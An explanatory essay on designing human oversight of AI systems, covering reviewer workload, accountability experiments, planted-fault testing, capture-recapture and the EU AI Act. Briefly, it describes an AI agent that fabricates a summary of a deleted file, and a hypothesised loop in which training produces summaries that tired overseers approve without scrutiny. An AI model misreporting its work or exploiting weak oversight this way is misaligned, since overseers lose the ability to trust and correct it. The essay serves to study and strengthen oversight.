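Gaube and colleagues illustrate these decisions with a system that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The system might miss a bleed, delay a diagnosis or lead doctors to treat a healthy patient. A radiologist can catch a missed bleed by looking at the scan. But if the system becomes less accurate after the hospital buys a new scanner, a radiologist who sees one patient at a time may never notice, because the change appears only in the results of many patients. So in the example, radiologists correct individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for gradual changes in the system.

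For each fault, the designer can ask whether any sign of it reaches the overseer, whether the overseer is likely to notice the sign, and whether they will understand it. A permission prompt that shows only `cargo build` contains no sign of a malicious component, so the remedy is a better prompt. A heatmap that highlights bone instead of lung contains a sign of a biased model, but a clinician needs training to recognise it. If no person could detect a fault, the designer has to find an automatic test for it or keep the system away from work where the fault would be dangerous.

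### Answering before seeing the AI's output

People often look at the machine's answer without checking the evidence, even when it is on the screen. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make a person think before accepting an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several. A person might have to record their own decision before seeing the AI's, or choose whether to see the AI's answer. They might also be asked, "What evidence would change your mind?"

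*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying or withholding an AI's suggestion, with 199 participants. Some people had to answer first and could then revise their answer, some had to click to see the suggestion, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that chooses software by asking users what they like could reject the most effective design.

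Answering first also means that the AI saves the person no time, since they still have to do the whole task. A hospital could limit the extra work by hiding the AI's answer on only a random tenth of scans. It could then compare the radiologists' independent readings of those scans with the AI's, and the radiologists would get some practice. The method doesn't suit work the person couldn't have done alone, but someone overseeing a coding agent can still write down beforehand which files should change and what the tests should show, and then compare the result with those notes.

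### Limiting the load

A reviewer who has six hours a day for checking and needs four minutes for each output can check 90 outputs a day. If the system produces 900 a day, requiring the reviewer to check every one leaves 24 seconds for each. It would be better to review the most dangerous outputs and a random sample of the others, and to admit that nobody has checked the rest.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the load on people who oversee agents. An organisation can specify which actions an agent may take without approval. It can let the agent finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees related actions side by side. It can also use software for anything that needs no judgement.

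Another way is to limit what people can send in. An academic conference, for example, could accept no more than five submissions from each author and require a video in which an author explains the work. The video would take authors some effort to make and would help reviewers quickly see whether the authors understand their own paper.

A limit on papers per author does not limit the total, though. If twice as many authors each sent one paper, all of them would be within the limit, but reviewers would have twice as much to read. To protect reviewers' time, a designer also has to limit how many papers reach each reviewer.

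Breaks and rotation also limit the load. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts shared among several people, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. Rest breaks help people in laboratory vigilance tasks, but Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how much any of these schedules helps someone overseeing an agent. A break can at best return people to the level at which they perform when fresh, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

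### Making people accountable for checking

Managers often hope that people will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this with 1,370 participants. Each participant played an employee reviewing something an AI system had written. In the first experiment, some read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others read that a basic check was enough and no manager would review the work.

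| Experiment | What the AI wrote | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Four social media posts for a clothes shop | One had false opening hours, another false delivery terms |
| 1B | A summary of customer reviews | It praised the colours, which no review mentioned |
| 2 | An email for a car dealer | It said an online-only offer was also valid in the showroom |
| 3 | A refund request | It left out a missing charger |
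| 4 | A clinic's appointment schedule | It ignored a doctor's break |
| 5 | A letter about a broken television | It blamed the customer's power supply and ignored a possible defect |

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. In the first three, more complacent people were also more likely to accept the wrong output. For the post with false opening hours, each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.75. Complacency had no significant relationship with accepting the two correct posts, so less complacent people were apparently better at telling correct posts from incorrect ones, not just more likely to reject posts in general.

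This is weaker support for accountability than it looks, because Le and Kunz analysed how accountable people *felt* rather than which instructions they received. They assigned the instructions at random but could not assign feelings, and a conscientious person may both feel accountable and check carefully. The earlier research on pilots had the same problem, since only the accountability that pilots already felt was associated with fewer errors.

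The effect of the instructions may also be small. In the first experiment, they raised felt accountability from 5.63 to 6.07 on a seven-point scale. According to the published estimates, a rise of that size would, by reducing complacency, lower acceptance of the false opening hours from 50% to about 48%. Only one group was told to verify thoroughly, which could account for some of this effect.

The later experiments suggest when accountability might matter more. The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the refund procedure was complicated and people had other urgent work. In the television experiment, complacent people were more inclined to trust the wrong letter if they expected managers to judge whether they followed the procedure, but not if they expected managers to judge the outcome. That is a reason to reward people for catching faults instead of for completing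 a checklist. A reviewer may go months without seeing a real fault, so managers could plant some to have outcomes to judge.

In the experiment with 160 retail workers, those with more years in the industry were not significantly less complacent, and those who felt more ready to use AI were more likely to accept the false summary.

### Time and authority to intervene

An overseer who notices a fault must also be able to act on it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need enough control over the system, enough information about the situation, and intentions that fit the role. Someone whose bonus depends on how many outputs they approve may have the control and the information but little reason to use them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an overseer who does not benefit from approval, and removing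 volume targets.

Sometimes the overseer cannot act fast enough. One group in Langer and colleagues' seminar considered a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars from a control room. If the overseer needs eight seconds to understand an alert, a car travelling at 100 km/h will have gone more than 220 metres before they act. The group therefore left urgent decisions to the car and gave the overseer less urgent ones, such as choosing another route or sending help. An alert would include the car's location, the reason it was sent and a short list of possible actions.

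The group also asked whether a safe state always exists. Stopping an agent that is drafting an email does no harm, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway might. If stopping is dangerous, the designer has to work out a safer fallback before the system goes into use, because the overseer will not have time to invent one.

### Keeping the overseer's skill

Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer use applies to office work too. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may stop noticing when a contract leaves out something important.

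The article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same, along with retraining for experts. This advice is sensible, but neither work shows how much practice is enough, and the amount needed probably differs between reading scans and drafting contracts.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are losing skill by testing them. Every few months, they could work through old cases with known answers, without AI. If their scores fall, they need more practice. Old cases are also safer to practise on. If doctors do find more with AI's help, they would miss more by practising on current patients without it.

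### What a second checker adds

Many organisations respond to missed faults by adding another reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%.

That calculation assumes that every fault is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Together, two reviewers catch 99% of the easy faults but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall, and most of the faults the second reviewer finds are ones the first also found.

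The pair does much better if the reviewers have different strengths:

| Checkers | Easy faults caught | Hard faults caught | All faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Two people with the same strengths | 99% | 51% | 75% |
| That person and one with opposite strengths | 93% | 93% | 93% |

In the last row, the second person catches 30% of the faults that are easy for the first person to catch and 90% of those that are hard. A programmer and a security specialist might come close to this, but two programmers with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, probably would not.

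Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound items, and one flag is enough, about 10% of sound items get flagged. Requiring both to flag an item cuts false alarms to 0.25%, but if all faults are equally hard to spot, it also cuts the share of faults caught to 36%.

These figures assume that people work as hard in pairs as they do alone, which may not be true. In Le and Kunz's experiment with the clinic, complacent people were less willing to check the schedule when their work depended on a team, but not when they worked independently. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two official overseers and noticed the risk that neither would feel responsible. Porter and colleagues found that four code reviewers did no better than two, which is another reason not to rely on adding reviewers. A second reviewer is more likely to help if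 the two have different tasks and don't see each other's verdicts until both have finished.

### Testing with planted faults

Airports have tested their security staff with planted faults for more than twenty years. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial, whether they caught it or missed it. This gives the airport a hit rate for each screener under real working conditions.

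The planted threats may also improve the screening they measure, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common and they get feedback. But screeners may learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library, and their score is weak evidence of whether they would spot a new kind of bomb that looks different from those pictures.

A hospital could plant wrong AI reports in the same way, provided that software withdraws each one before it affects a patient. Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 planted faults. This doesn't prove that they never miss one. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score is

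(1 − m)³⁰

A reviewer with a 10% miss rate would catch all 30 planted faults only about 4% of the time. So if the hospital's reviewer catches all 30, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 planted faults, all of them caught. If the reviewer catches 28 of the 30, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%.

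These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. If the hospital plants obvious mistakes, a perfect score shows only that reviewers catch obvious mistakes. Real faults found late, such as those in complaints and accident reports, are good models for planted ones because they have already got past a reviewer.

If one output in 200 is planted and a reviewer checks 100 a day, collecting 30 results for that reviewer takes 60 working days. Pooling the results of ten reviewers cuts this to six days, but a good average can hide one reviewer who approves everything.

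The test should also continue after the reviewer notices the fault, because a manager needs to know how long it took to stop the system and whether the correction was right. Langer and colleagues' seminar report suggests comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. An organisation can do this by keeping the AI's original outputs and having an independent expert judge a sample of them alongside the reviewers' final versions.

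Organisations can also plant tests for the agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that somebody has deliberately deleted. If the agent produces a summary anyway, its reports need checking against the raw records.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might reuse the data to judge staff. The measures can also become useless once people know about them. If a manager treats fast approvals as a sign of carelessness, a reviewer can open the document, wait a minute and approve it unread, although catching a planted fault is much harder to fake.

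### Estimating what everyone missed

Planted faults measure how well reviewers find faults, while capture-recapture estimates how many real faults remain. Capture-recapture compares two reviewers' lists of faults, as Porter and colleagues tried at Lucent. Biologists developed the method to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many in a second catch have marks.

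Suppose Ana finds 12 faults in a document and Ben, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's faults. If he also found half of all the faults in the document, the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

This estimate tends to be too low, because faults that are easy for Ana are usually easy for Ben as well. Suppose a document has 20 faults, 10 easy and 10 hard, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 12 faults, and 9 are on both lists. The formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 9, or 16. The reviewers have found 15 between them, so the estimate implies that one fault remains, when there are five.

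The estimate also comes out too low if the reviewers talk to each other, since that makes their lists more alike. It leaves out any fault that neither reviewer could have seen. It is also imprecise when the numbers are small. With five faults in common instead of six, Ana and Ben's estimate would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. The method is most useful as a warning. If it suggests that many faults remain, there are probably at least that many, unless the reviewers were looking for different things.

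### Oversight as a legal duty

In Langer and colleagues' report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains what the EU's AI Act requires for overseeing high-risk systems. Under Article 14, people must oversee the system while it is in use, in a way that suits its risks, autonomy and setting. They must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The developer decides which measures are appropriate, and under Article 26 the organisation using the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act contains little detail about technical design, and it does not require private users to oversee the systems they use at home.

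Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. But awareness is a limited remedy. When Skitka and colleagues trained people about this bias, the training did not help them notice problems that the computer had missed.

Under the 2024 Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2027 for those in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should therefore check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its type of system.

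### When an oversight rule makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests people cannot. Under such a policy, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person.

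Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism, agreeing that oversight can create an illusion of control and that some systems may be impossible for people to oversee. To make oversight arrangements specific enough to examine, they provide a template in which an organisation records the system's risks and known failures, who watches for them, what information those people receive, and what they can do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it exposed gaps such as the unclear responsibilities in the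 hiring example. But completing the template doesn't show that overseers will catch more faults, so testing is still needed to provide the evidence Green demands.

The evidence against human oversight is also too mixed to fully support Green's argument. Sterz and colleagues describe cases in which operators did catch an automatic system's errors. Even a checker who is less accurate than the AI can help by catching different faults, as the pair with opposite strengths did, as long as they don't also overrule too many correct decisions. This responds to a more basic objection that Sterz and colleagues discuss, that it seems odd to have experts correct an AI when organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to make better decisions than experts. An agency can measure whether a particular overseer helps before relying on them.

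Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI gradually makes people worse at it. A person who passes a test in their first month may fail it two years later, after losing practice and getting used to approving. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries without much thought, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such summaries.

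One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired or unskilled overseer may not use them well.

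Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence for some parts of this argument than for others. The Polish colonoscopy study supports the claim that people can lose skills while using AI. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people would miss more faults. The feedback loop remains a hypothesis. An organisation could test the central claim by giving its overseers equally difficult planted faults every few months for two years, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who still do the work by hand.
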